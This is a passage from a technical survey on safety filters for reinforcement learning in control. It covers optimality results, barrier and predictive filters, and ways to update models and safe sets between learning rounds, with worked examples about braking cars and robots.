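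This argument holds however the filter corrects an unsafe proposal. A filter that switches to full braking has the same optimum as one that picks the nearest safe input, because the best policy proposes the best safe input itself. Training doesn't need a correction penalty either. Zhang and colleagues follow this reasoning with their humanoid. They optimize only the task reward, hold the learned filter fixed during each PPO update and prove a similar equivalence for a perfect filter.

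The theorem describes the best policy but gives little guidance on how to find it. Oh and colleagues show that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges in the filtered environment if it still explores enough there. They give no rate of convergence, so action aliasing can slow learning without contradicting the theorem.

The experiments used two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated problems. In one, a small two-wheeled car had to reach a goal among pillars. In the other, it had to drive fast round a circle inside a square wall. One filter was a shield that simulated a learned fallback policy for up to 100 steps and required the car to come almost to a stop. The other relied on a learned safety value. All the filtered policies used soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, and each method ran with five random seeds.

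The shield allowed no violations in either task. The filter with the learned value allowed some, but fewer than occurred with two unfiltered baselines. Final returns with either filter matched or exceeded the baselines' returns, and the shield gave the highest return on the circle task.

Neither filter was perfect, so the experiments support the training recipe more than the theorem. The benchmark provides no equations of motion, so the simulated runs had to come from the simulator, and the filter's model was exact. The filter may also have to simulate 100 steps to approve one. Oh et al. plot progress against training steps, which leaves out this extra computation.

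### What optimal means with a cheaper filter

Most fast filters certify a set $S$ smaller than $S^*$. The proof still holds with $S$ in place of $S^*$ and the set of inputs the filter accepts in place of $U^*(x)$. Training can then still match the best policy that the filter accepts, but that policy may be worse than the best safe one, and further training cannot remove the difference.

Suppose the car starts at rest 20 m from the wall and has to stop as close to it as possible in the shortest time. It can accelerate and brake at 5 m/s². The best result depends on the filter.

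| Filter | Best possible result |
|---|---|
| Largest safe set | At the wall after 4.0 s |
| Safe set that assumes brakes of 3 m/s² | At the wall after 4.6 s |
| Predictive filter, 10-step plans ending at standstill | At the wall after 5.3 s |
| Barrier filter with the largest safe set and gain 0.5 per second | Within 10 cm of the wall after 10.6 s at the earliest |

The predictive filter's 10-step plan limits the car to 4.5 m/s. The barrier filter protects the largest safe set, but its gain keeps the spare distance at or above $20e^{-0.5t}$ metres after $t$ seconds. The loss therefore depends on more than the size of the certified set, since a filter can also reject safe inputs inside it. On a task that keeps the car slow and far from any wall, all four filters could allow the same best policy.

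Shielding and the line search between a backup input and the policy's proposal take little computation but make crude corrections. These corrections do not affect the optimum if the filter accepts every proposal that leads into its certified set. They can still affect learning, because the policy has to find the better inputs itself.

The theorem also requires the filter's output to depend only on the current state and the proposed action. A predictive filter that falls back on a stored plan breaks this condition, because its output also depends on when the last successful plan was made and possibly on whether the solver met its deadline. The safety proof still holds, but the same proposal in the same state can have different results. A designer could restore the condition by treating the stored plan as part of the state, but this would make the learning problem much larger.

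### Blending instead of switching

Hard corrections can disrupt learning badly in practice. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a cart-pole whose backup controller always returns the cart to the centre. The policy's task was to hold the cart at the centre, 0.1 m away or 0.2 m away. With a hard switch to the backup controller, learning stalled after about 20,000 steps for the two off-centre targets, and the critic's error rose sharply. The optimality theorem does not apply to this filter, because it took over whenever the state came too close to the edge of the safe set, even if the policy's proposed action was safe.

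Their alternative, AutoSafe, mixes the two commands like the filter on the F-16, but gives the backup policy the weight

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1}.$$

The margin $m$ is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 on its boundary, where the backup controller takes over completely. Training adjusts the sharpness $p$ along with the policy's other parameters. Halfway to the boundary, the backup controller's share of the applied input is 38% for $p=1$ and 8% for $p=5$. The learner receives a gradient everywhere inside the set because the applied input always changes with the policy's proposal there. The mixing also reduces the exploration noise as the machine approaches the boundary.

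AutoSafe had no violations in four simulated tasks with five seeds each. On a quadrotor, its return was 741, compared with 17.5 for the hard switch with the same kind of backup controller. The difference on a quadruped was well within the spread between runs, and the hard switch did slightly better on a blood glucose task. Smooth mixing therefore seems to matter most when hard interventions are frequent. AutoSafe needs no online optimization, and it ran at 50 Hz on a Raspberry Pi during learning on a real cart-pole.

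The mixture also changes safe proposals, which makes the filter less permissive. If the car is halfway to the boundary with $p=1$ and the backup policy brakes fully, a request for full acceleration produces only about 1.2 m/s². A larger $p$ reduces this restriction but makes the switch sharper again.

### Optimizing a controller through a barrier filter

A filter can keep a machine safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. Suppose a robot that controls its own velocity has to reach the origin, with a round obstacle of radius 1 centred at $(2,0)$. At $(3,0)$, the point on the obstacle's edge farthest from the origin, the controller commands a velocity straight into the obstacle. The barrier filter removes the part of a command that points into the obstacle. Here that is the whole command, so the robot stops permanently.

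The controller determines whether this point is a trap. With $u_p = -(x_1,x_2)$, a robot slightly off the axis slides round the obstacle and reaches the origin. With $u_p = -(x_1,4x_2)$, the stronger sideways pull brings the robot back to the axis, and every robot that arrives near the point gets stuck. Without the obstacle, the robot would reach the origin under either controller.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, remove such traps by training the controller and parts of the filter together. They consider linear systems $\dot x = Ax+Bu$ with controllers $u_p=-Kx$. The training adjusts $K$, the barrier's gain and the weights that define the nearest safe input, while the barrier $h$ stays fixed. It simulates the filtered system from many starting states and minimizes

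$$\|x(T)\|^2 + 0.1\int_0^T \|x(t)\|^2\,dt,$$

which is large for a robot that gets stuck far from the origin.

Each gradient requires differentiating through every filter call in every simulation. With 512 simulations of 10 seconds and steps of 0.02 s, that would be 256,000 calls per update. Chen and colleagues keep this affordable by merging all the barriers $h_1,\dots,h_M$ into one,

$$\tilde h(x) = -\frac1\beta \log \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-\beta h_j(x)},$$

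so that the filter has a closed-form solution and needs no solver. The merged barrier is never larger than the smallest $h_j$, so it is safe to use, and it is smaller by at most $(\log M)/\beta$. In their largest example, with five elliptical obstacles, four walls and $\beta=5$, the difference is at most 0.44. In the worst case, this has the effect of making an obstacle 20% longer and wider.

The convergence result has two parts. First, if the initial controller stabilizes the system without a filter, every updated controller does too, so a designer can stop training at any time. The method ensures this by restricting each update to a region where the stability conditions are guaranteed to hold. Second, if the error in the estimated gradient is at most $\epsilon$ and $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient changes, training reaches a point where the next update has size at most $4\epsilon/L$.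 When $\epsilon$ is small, this point is close to one that satisfies the usual conditions for a constrained local optimum.

This is weaker than the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which concerns the best safe policy of any form. Training may end at a poor local solution, and the stability guarantee does not rule out traps because it covers the controller without its filter. The proof also assumes that the training cost is smooth, but the filter's formula has a kink where the filter starts to intervene. Averaging over many starting states may smooth the cost, but the paper does not prove this. The barrier filter's safety guarantee assumes continuous time and an exact model, but it does not depend on the training result, the stability guarantee or the smoothness of the cost.

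Chen and colleagues tested the method on point robots in the plane. With five obstacles, the initial controller had three stopping points that attracted nearby robots. After training, the remaining stopping points were all unstable, and the robot reached the origin from every sampled starting state. One such point is unavoidable for a single obstacle with a linear controller, so this result is close to the best possible. The examples have two states, two inputs and no disturbances, and Chen and colleagues leave nonlinear systems to future work.

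## Updating the model and the safe set between rounds of learning, 2016 to 2026

A filter that stays fixed during training stays as conservative as it was at the start. For example, if the designer allowed for weak brakes, the filter still makes the car keep a long following distance after a thousand stops have shown that the brakes are strong. Refitting the model and the safe set to the new data would make the filter more permissive, but the invariance proof covers only one set $S$ and one error bound, so it does not cover a switch to new ones.

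### How an update can break the proof

After an update, the current state may lie outside the new safe set. Suppose the filter assumes the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s² and has let the car, travelling at 10 m/s, come within 10 m of the wall. New data then lower the estimate to 4 m/s². The new safe set requires 12.5 m at that speed, so the filter's problem has no solution. Full braking would still stop the car in time if the old estimate was right, but the new filter cannot certify this.

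The new error bound may also be wrong. Suppose the first filter was designed for braking at 4 m/s², and the designer raises this to 5 m/s² after a week of driving on dry roads. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the new filter lets a car traveling at 10 m/s get within 10 m of a wall before braking, and the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s, whereas the old filter would have stopped it in time.

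Three conditions together prevent both failures. Let $\theta^*$ be the machine's true parameters and $\Theta_j$ the set of parameters that the designer still considers possible after update $j$. First, the machine has to start in a state that is safe for every parameter in $\Theta_0$. Second, the sets may only shrink and must never lose the true value:

$$\theta^* \in \Theta_{j+1} \subseteq \Theta_j.$$

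Third, the filter's plan from before the update must remain valid afterwards. For a predictive filter that plans for every parameter in the set, this follows from the second condition, because a plan that works for every parameter in $\Theta_j$ also works for any subset of $\Theta_j$. The designer must also keep or enlarge the terminal set, because the plan might end outside a new set that does not contain the old one.

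Suppose the car's unknown parameter is its braking power, initially between 4 and 6 m/s², and each braking test measures it to within 0.5 m/s². A measurement of 5.0 narrows the range to 4.5 to 5.5. A second measurement of 5.3 allows 4.8 to 5.8, and the overlap is 4.8 to 5.5. The distance the filter requires at 10 m/s falls from 12.5 m to 11.1 m and then to 10.4 m. Taking the overlap can never widen the range, so the required distance never rises and an update never leaves the car outside its safe set.

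This procedure assumes the true value is constant. If the brakes later wear to 4.5 m/s², a measurement of 4.7 gives a range of 4.2 to 5.2. The overlap with the stored range is 4.8 to 5.2, which excludes the true value even though it looks like an improvement.

If neither the old safe set nor the new one contains the other, a designer can keep both filters. The union of two safe sets is safe, so the machine can use the new filter in states which that filter certifies and the old one elsewhere in the union. This works only if both error bounds are valid for the real machine.

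### Safe sets from successful runs

*Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) enlarges the terminal set without computing an invariant set. Its method is a complete controller for a task that starts from the same state every time, such as a lap of a race track. The controller is structured like a predictive filter, but it minimizes the task's cost function instead of the distance to a learner's proposal.

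After run $j$, the controller stores every state from every run that reached the goal:

$$SS^j = \bigcup_{i \,\in\, \text{successful runs up to } j}\; \{x_0^i,\, x_1^i,\, x_2^i,\dots\}.$$

Each stored state is safe because the controller has also stored a sequence of inputs that took the machine from that state to the goal. In the next run, every plan has to end in one of the stored states. The set only grows, since the controller never deletes a successful run.

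In the feasibility proof, the first $N$ steps of an earlier successful run form a valid plan at the start of a new run. At each later step, the controller can drop the input it just used and append the input that followed the stored endpoint in the earlier run. That input leads to another stored state, so the new plan is also valid.

Rosolia and Borrelli also prove that the cost never increases from one run to the next. The cost of a plan includes the lowest recorded cost of finishing the task from where the plan ends. The controller can always repeat the previous run, so it chooses a different plan only if that plan's cost is no higher.

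With this method, a short horizon no longer limits the car's speed permanently. Full braking slows the car by 5 m/s in ten steps, so a 10-step filter whose plans must end at standstill cannot certify speeds above 5 m/s. Suppose the first run reaches 2 m/s and ends in a safe stop. If the second run's plans can end in states from the first, it can reach about 7 m/s. The third run can go faster still by ending its plans in states from the second.

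The theorem assumes an exact model and one successful initial run. The initial run is often easy to obtain, since a race car, for example, can first follow the track very slowly. The exact model is a much stronger assumption, because with even a small disturbance, replaying the recorded inputs leads to slightly different states, which are not guaranteed to be safe.

A set of separate points also makes the planning problem hard to solve. The solver has to choose one of the stored endpoints, which makes the problem an integer program even when the dynamics are linear. If the dynamics are linear and the constraints convex, a designer can add the states between the points to the set, because averaging two safe plans gives a safe plan from the average of their starting states. This can fail when an obstacle lies between two recorded routes, because the averaged route may hit it.

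### Nested parameter sets in a safety filter

The adaptive predictive filter that Didier and colleagues published in 2021 meets the three conditions without an exact model. It covers linear machines of the form

$$x^+ = A(\theta)\,x + B(\theta)\,u + w, \qquad w \in W,$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend linearly on the unknown parameters, apart from a constant term. After each step, the filter keeps only the parameters that could explain what it has just measured:

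$$\Theta_k = \Theta_{k-1} \cap \{\theta : x_k - A(\theta)x_{k-1} - B(\theta)u_{k-1} \in W\}.$$

The parameter sets $\Theta_k$ are nested by construction, and they contain the true parameters if $\Theta_0$ does and $W$ contains every disturbance that occurs. The filter plans a tube, a sequence of sets that contains the machine's future states for every parameter value in $\Theta_k$ and every disturbance in $W$. Shrinking $\Theta_k$ can add certifiable states but cannot remove any.

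Each measurement can add faces to the parameter set, which would slow the filter down over time. The designer can prevent this by storing only a box around the set. Updating the box takes two small linear programs per parameter. Didier and colleagues also allow statistical estimates, whose confidence sets are not always nested, so the filter adopts a new set only if it lies inside the current one.

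Like the original PSF, the basic version of this paper's filter needs no invariant terminal set and falls back on its last successful plan. Here that plan is a tube with a feedback correction, so the machine stays inside it despite disturbances. This version is safe, but its optimization is not recursively feasible. A second version requires a terminal set that is invariant for every parameter in $\Theta_0$, and the paper proves that this version is also recursively feasible.

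This filter enlarges its terminal set with earlier plans. These plans are also tubes, so they remain valid under disturbances, unlike the runs that learning MPC stores. The set can include the states between the plans because the model is linear and the planning problem is convex.

The simulated test used a chain of masses connected by springs of unknown stiffness. The learning controller trained during the 30-second run, and the filter prevented all constraint violations. The table gives the volume of the certified set as a share of the constraint set, estimated from 100,000 random states. The first row is for the linear predictive filter from 2018, which has to treat the unknown stiffness as an extra disturbance.

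| Filter | 3 masses, 6 states | 8 masses, 16 states |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 filter, no adaptation | 38% | Terminal set could not be computed |
| Adaptive filter at the start | 62% | 24% |
| After 150 parameter updates | 75% | 48% |
| With the enlarged terminal set as well | 79% | 53% |

Most of the gain came from learning the parameters. The enlarged terminal set added less, though it might matter more with a shorter horizon. The planning problem took an average of 6 ms to solve for three masses and 340 ms for eight. The sampling period was 200 ms, so the eight-mass filter would have been too slow for a real machine.

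### Feasibility along both time and runs

*Iterative Learning Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems*, by Zuliani, Balta and colleagues (2025), returns to repeated tasks but drops the exact model. The dynamics contain an unknown function $f$ in addition to known linear terms and noise:

$$x^+ = A_t\,x + B_t\,u + w + f(x,t), \qquad \|w\| \le \bar w.$$

The known matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ may differ from one time step to the next.

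The designer knows a bound $m$ on how fast $f$ changes with the state. Each run gives one noisy measurement of $f$ per time step, and $m$ allows the designer to use that measurement to bound $f$ at nearby states. Suppose $\bar w = 0.06$ and $m = 0.2$, as in the paper's simulation, and the first run measures 0.30 at some state. The true value there is within $\bar w$ of the measurement, so it lies between 0.24 and 0.36. A second run passes 0.1 away and measures 0.38. This puts the value at the first state between 0.30 and 0.46, a wider range because $f$ may change by up to 0.02 over that distance. Together, the two measurements narrow the value to between 0.30 and 0.36, half the width of the first range.

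The controller keeps a ball around each planned state that contains the real one. If the plan follows states visited before, the radius of this ball develops as

$$\eta(t+1) = \big(\|A+BK\| + m\big)\,\eta(t) + \rho(t) + \bar w,$$

where $K$ is the feedback that steers the machine back to its plan and $\rho$ bounds the remaining uncertainty about $f$. In the simulation the factor in front of $\eta$ is about 0.76. After the first run $\rho = 0.06$, and the radius settles at about 0.5. If the controller learned $f$ perfectly at those states, the radius would settle at 0.25. The effect on the input is larger. Its limit is 0.85, and the feedback has to reserve about 0.70 of that at first but only 0.35 later, so the room for the planned input grows from 0.15 to 0.50.

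Between runs, an optimization chooses a complete plan for the next run. For each time step, it can base its estimate of $f$ on the latest run or keep the estimate from the previous plan. The proof relies on the second option. If the optimization keeps every old estimate, the previous plan is still valid because the uncertainty around those estimates has not grown, so a valid plan exists before every run if one existed before the first. If the optimization always used the latest run, the previous plan might no longer be valid.

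During a run, a second optimization replans at every step. By the usual argument, the old plan remains feasible after its first input is dropped, because the measured state lies in the ball that the old plan predicted. No terminal invariant set is needed because the task ends after a fixed number of steps. The first run needs a trajectory that satisfies the constraints with the largest margins.

Zuliani and colleagues prove feasibility over time and across runs, and the machine never violates a constraint if $m$ and $\bar w$ are correct. Their theorem that the planned trajectory converges close to the desired one needs stronger assumptions, including that plans never touch the limits of the tightened constraints. In the simulation, a two-state batch process tracked its reference far better after 50 runs than at the start.

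Both feasibility proofs use only the constraints, so they would also hold if the online optimization minimized the distance to a learner's proposal. The method would then be a safety filter for repeated tasks, though the results about cost and convergence would no longer apply.

Between runs, the method solves a mixed-integer program with one binary variable per time step, or 30 in the simulation. The online problem is convex, and the program between runs is also convex if $f$ is affine in the state.

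### An ensemble of neural networks as the model

Linear models and known rates of change are hard to obtain for a walking robot or a drone in fast flight. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) builds a predictive filter, UPSi, on an ensemble of neural networks that each predict the mean and spread of the next state. The spread represents noise in the machine, while disagreement between the networks indicates a lack of data.

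A planner can exploit errors in a learned model by choosing a plan that looks safe only because the model is wrong. UPSi therefore restricts plans to states and inputs where the networks agree. For a single state variable, the condition is

$$\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + \hat\sigma^2} \ge \xi,$$

where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the predicted noise variance and $\hat\sigma^2$ the variance between the networks' means. With a noise variance of 0.01, a disagreement of 0.0025 gives 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.04 gives 0.2. With several state variables, the filter averages this ratio over them.

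UPSi computes an ellipsoid around each planned state. The ellipsoid grows with the noise, the deviation carried over from the previous step and the error of linearizing the networks. The main theorem states that these ellipsoids contain every state the real machine can reach. It assumes known bounds on the noise and on the curvature of the dynamics. It also assumes that, wherever the networks agree, they have no bias and do not underestimate the noise. The guarantee depends most on this last assumption, which can fail because networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong.

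A second theorem proves that a valid plan exists at every later step, but it needs further assumptions. One is that the ellipsoids computed after a new measurement fit inside the old ones. Another is that retraining never increases the noise estimate or shrinks the region where the networks agree. UPSi assumes this kind of nesting, whereas the 2021 filter guarantees it by intersecting sets. Ordinary training does not ensure it, since new data can make networks disagree where they agreed before.

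Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the ellipsoids on a simulated cart-pole by running 100,000 trajectories from one starting state, and all of them stayed inside. This result supports the theorem for one plan and a very well-trained model.

The learning experiments used a simpler filter. It propagates the uncertainty without the linearization error and applies no feedback correction. It also softens the constraints and requires only the planned states themselves to lie where the networks agree. To enlarge the terminal set, it fills the gaps between states from earlier plans, a step that is not generally valid for nonlinear machines. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantees.

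The simplified UPSi led to fewer violations than XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter, on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone with 12 state variables, with eight training runs each. The difference was larger on the cart-pole and the drone. Frauenknecht and colleagues show the violations as curves and call the reduction substantial. Returns matched those of the same learning method without a filter. The planning problem converges slowly, which they list among the main limitations.

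### Retraining the filter and the policy in turn

Another method from the same group at RWTH Aachen University avoids online planning. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train the filter itself by reinforcement learning inside the learned model. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, repeats three steps:

1. Fit an ensemble of networks to all the data collected so far.
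2. Train a new filter from scratch, using only simulated runs in the ensemble.
3. Train a new policy through this filter, in the model and on the machine, and add the machine's data to the data set.

The filter permits the inputs on one side of a plane, $a^\top u \ge b$, and applies the permitted input closest to the proposal. A network chooses the plane for each state by producing a vector $g$ with a length between 0 and 1:

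$$a = \frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad b = (2\|g\|-1)\,\|a\|_1.$$

The direction of $g$ sets which inputs the filter favours, and the length of $g$ sets how strict the filter is. With a single input between −1 and 1, $g = 0.75$ permits only inputs of 0.5 or more, while $g = -0.25$ permits everything up to 0.5. Every such plane passes through the range of possible inputs, so the filter's problem always has a solution, though that solution may be unsafe. In tests, a filter that learned $a$ and $b$ directly did not become reliable.

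During training, the filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the machine satisfies its constraints and the ensemble's uncertainty is low. If the machine violates a constraint or the uncertainty becomes too high, the run ends with a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. A small extra penalty on the length of $g$ discourages unnecessary strictness.

Eisele and colleagues prove that each $g$ corresponds to exactly one plane and that the filter's expected reward $Q$ gives a lower bound on the expected time until failure:

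$$\mathbb{E}[T] \ge \log_\gamma \frac{1-(1-\gamma)Q}{2}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $Q = 90$, the bound is about 298 steps. It applies to an average and requires the exact value of $Q$, but the algorithm has only a network's estimate of $Q$ for the learned model. The paper does not prove that the real machine stays safe, or that a new filter still accepts the states that the old one allowed. Because retraining takes place between rounds, a new filter that rejects previously allowed states is a problem mainly for the states in which new episodes start.

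Dyna-SAuR nevertheless performed well in tests. On a cart-pole that had to travel almost to the end of its track, it failed at most once in each of ten training runs. On the cart-pole and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six inputs, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the three methods it was compared with. It had the highest return of the safe methods on the cart-pole and about matched the best of them on Walker. A method without safety measures had a higher return on both tasks.

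The failure counts exclude the initial data, which a separate controller collected without safety constraints. This took 30,000 steps for the cart-pole and 4 million for Walker. Each later round added 40,000 steps, so Walker's unprotected phase was as long as 100 protected rounds. A team with existing logs from a robot could start from those, but without logs, much of the danger would come before the filter exists.

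Eisele and colleagues also checked whether the cart-pole's ensemble was accurate in the region where its predictions counted as certain. In the first five rounds, every state-input pair tested in that region had a one-step error below 0.01, and the region grew as data was added. The results are encouraging for the cart-pole, but the tests covered two slices through the four-dimensional state space and do not bound the error outside them.

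### The repeated offline cost

Many filters are fast because the designer did the work beforehand for one particular model. The designer has to redo that work when the model changes. The table gives the time each update would take, using figures for the filters described so far.

| Filter | What a new model requires | Time |
|---|---|---|
| HJ value on a six-state grid | New value function | About 9 hours (estimate) |
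| Learned PCBF for the miniature race car | New training values and network | About 22 hours, mostly on 48 cores |
| Verified value network, two to six states | New training and verification | 2 to 33 minutes |
| Dyna-SAuR, cart-pole | New filter network | About 40 minutes |
| Dyna-SAuR, Walker | New filter network | About 7 hours |
| Zonotope set for the ten-state pendulum chain | New safe set | About 1 second |
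| Adaptive predictive filter | New parameter bounds | Two small linear programs per parameter at each step |

Frequent updates can cancel out the computing time that a learned filter saves. Suppose a designer updated the race car's model every 40,000 steps, as often as Dyna-SAuR does. The exact PCBF filter takes 500 ms per step, or 5.6 hours for the whole round. The learned filter needs 22 hours of preparation before the round, so it would use far more computation in total. It could still be the better choice on a real car, because the exact filter is much too slow to run while the car is moving. In a simulator that can be paused while the filter runs, the exact filter would finish sooner.

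For Walker, one training run took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, enough for at most three 7-hour filter trainings. Eisele and colleagues suggest reusing earlier filters and policies instead of starting from scratch, which would probably save time.

For a predictive filter, a new model only changes the numbers in the planning problem. The zonotope set is an exception among the precomputed filters, because a designer could recompute it while the machine is running. It applies to linear models, however. The new set also may not contain the current state, so the filter would have to keep the old set as well.

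The machine can keep working during a long recomputation if the old error bound was right, because the old filter is still safe, though more cautious than necessary. If a measurement contradicts every parameter the designer considered possible, the proof that the old filter is safe no longer holds. The machine should then stop as safely as it can and wait for the new filter, which would take most of a working day to compute for a robot like Walker.
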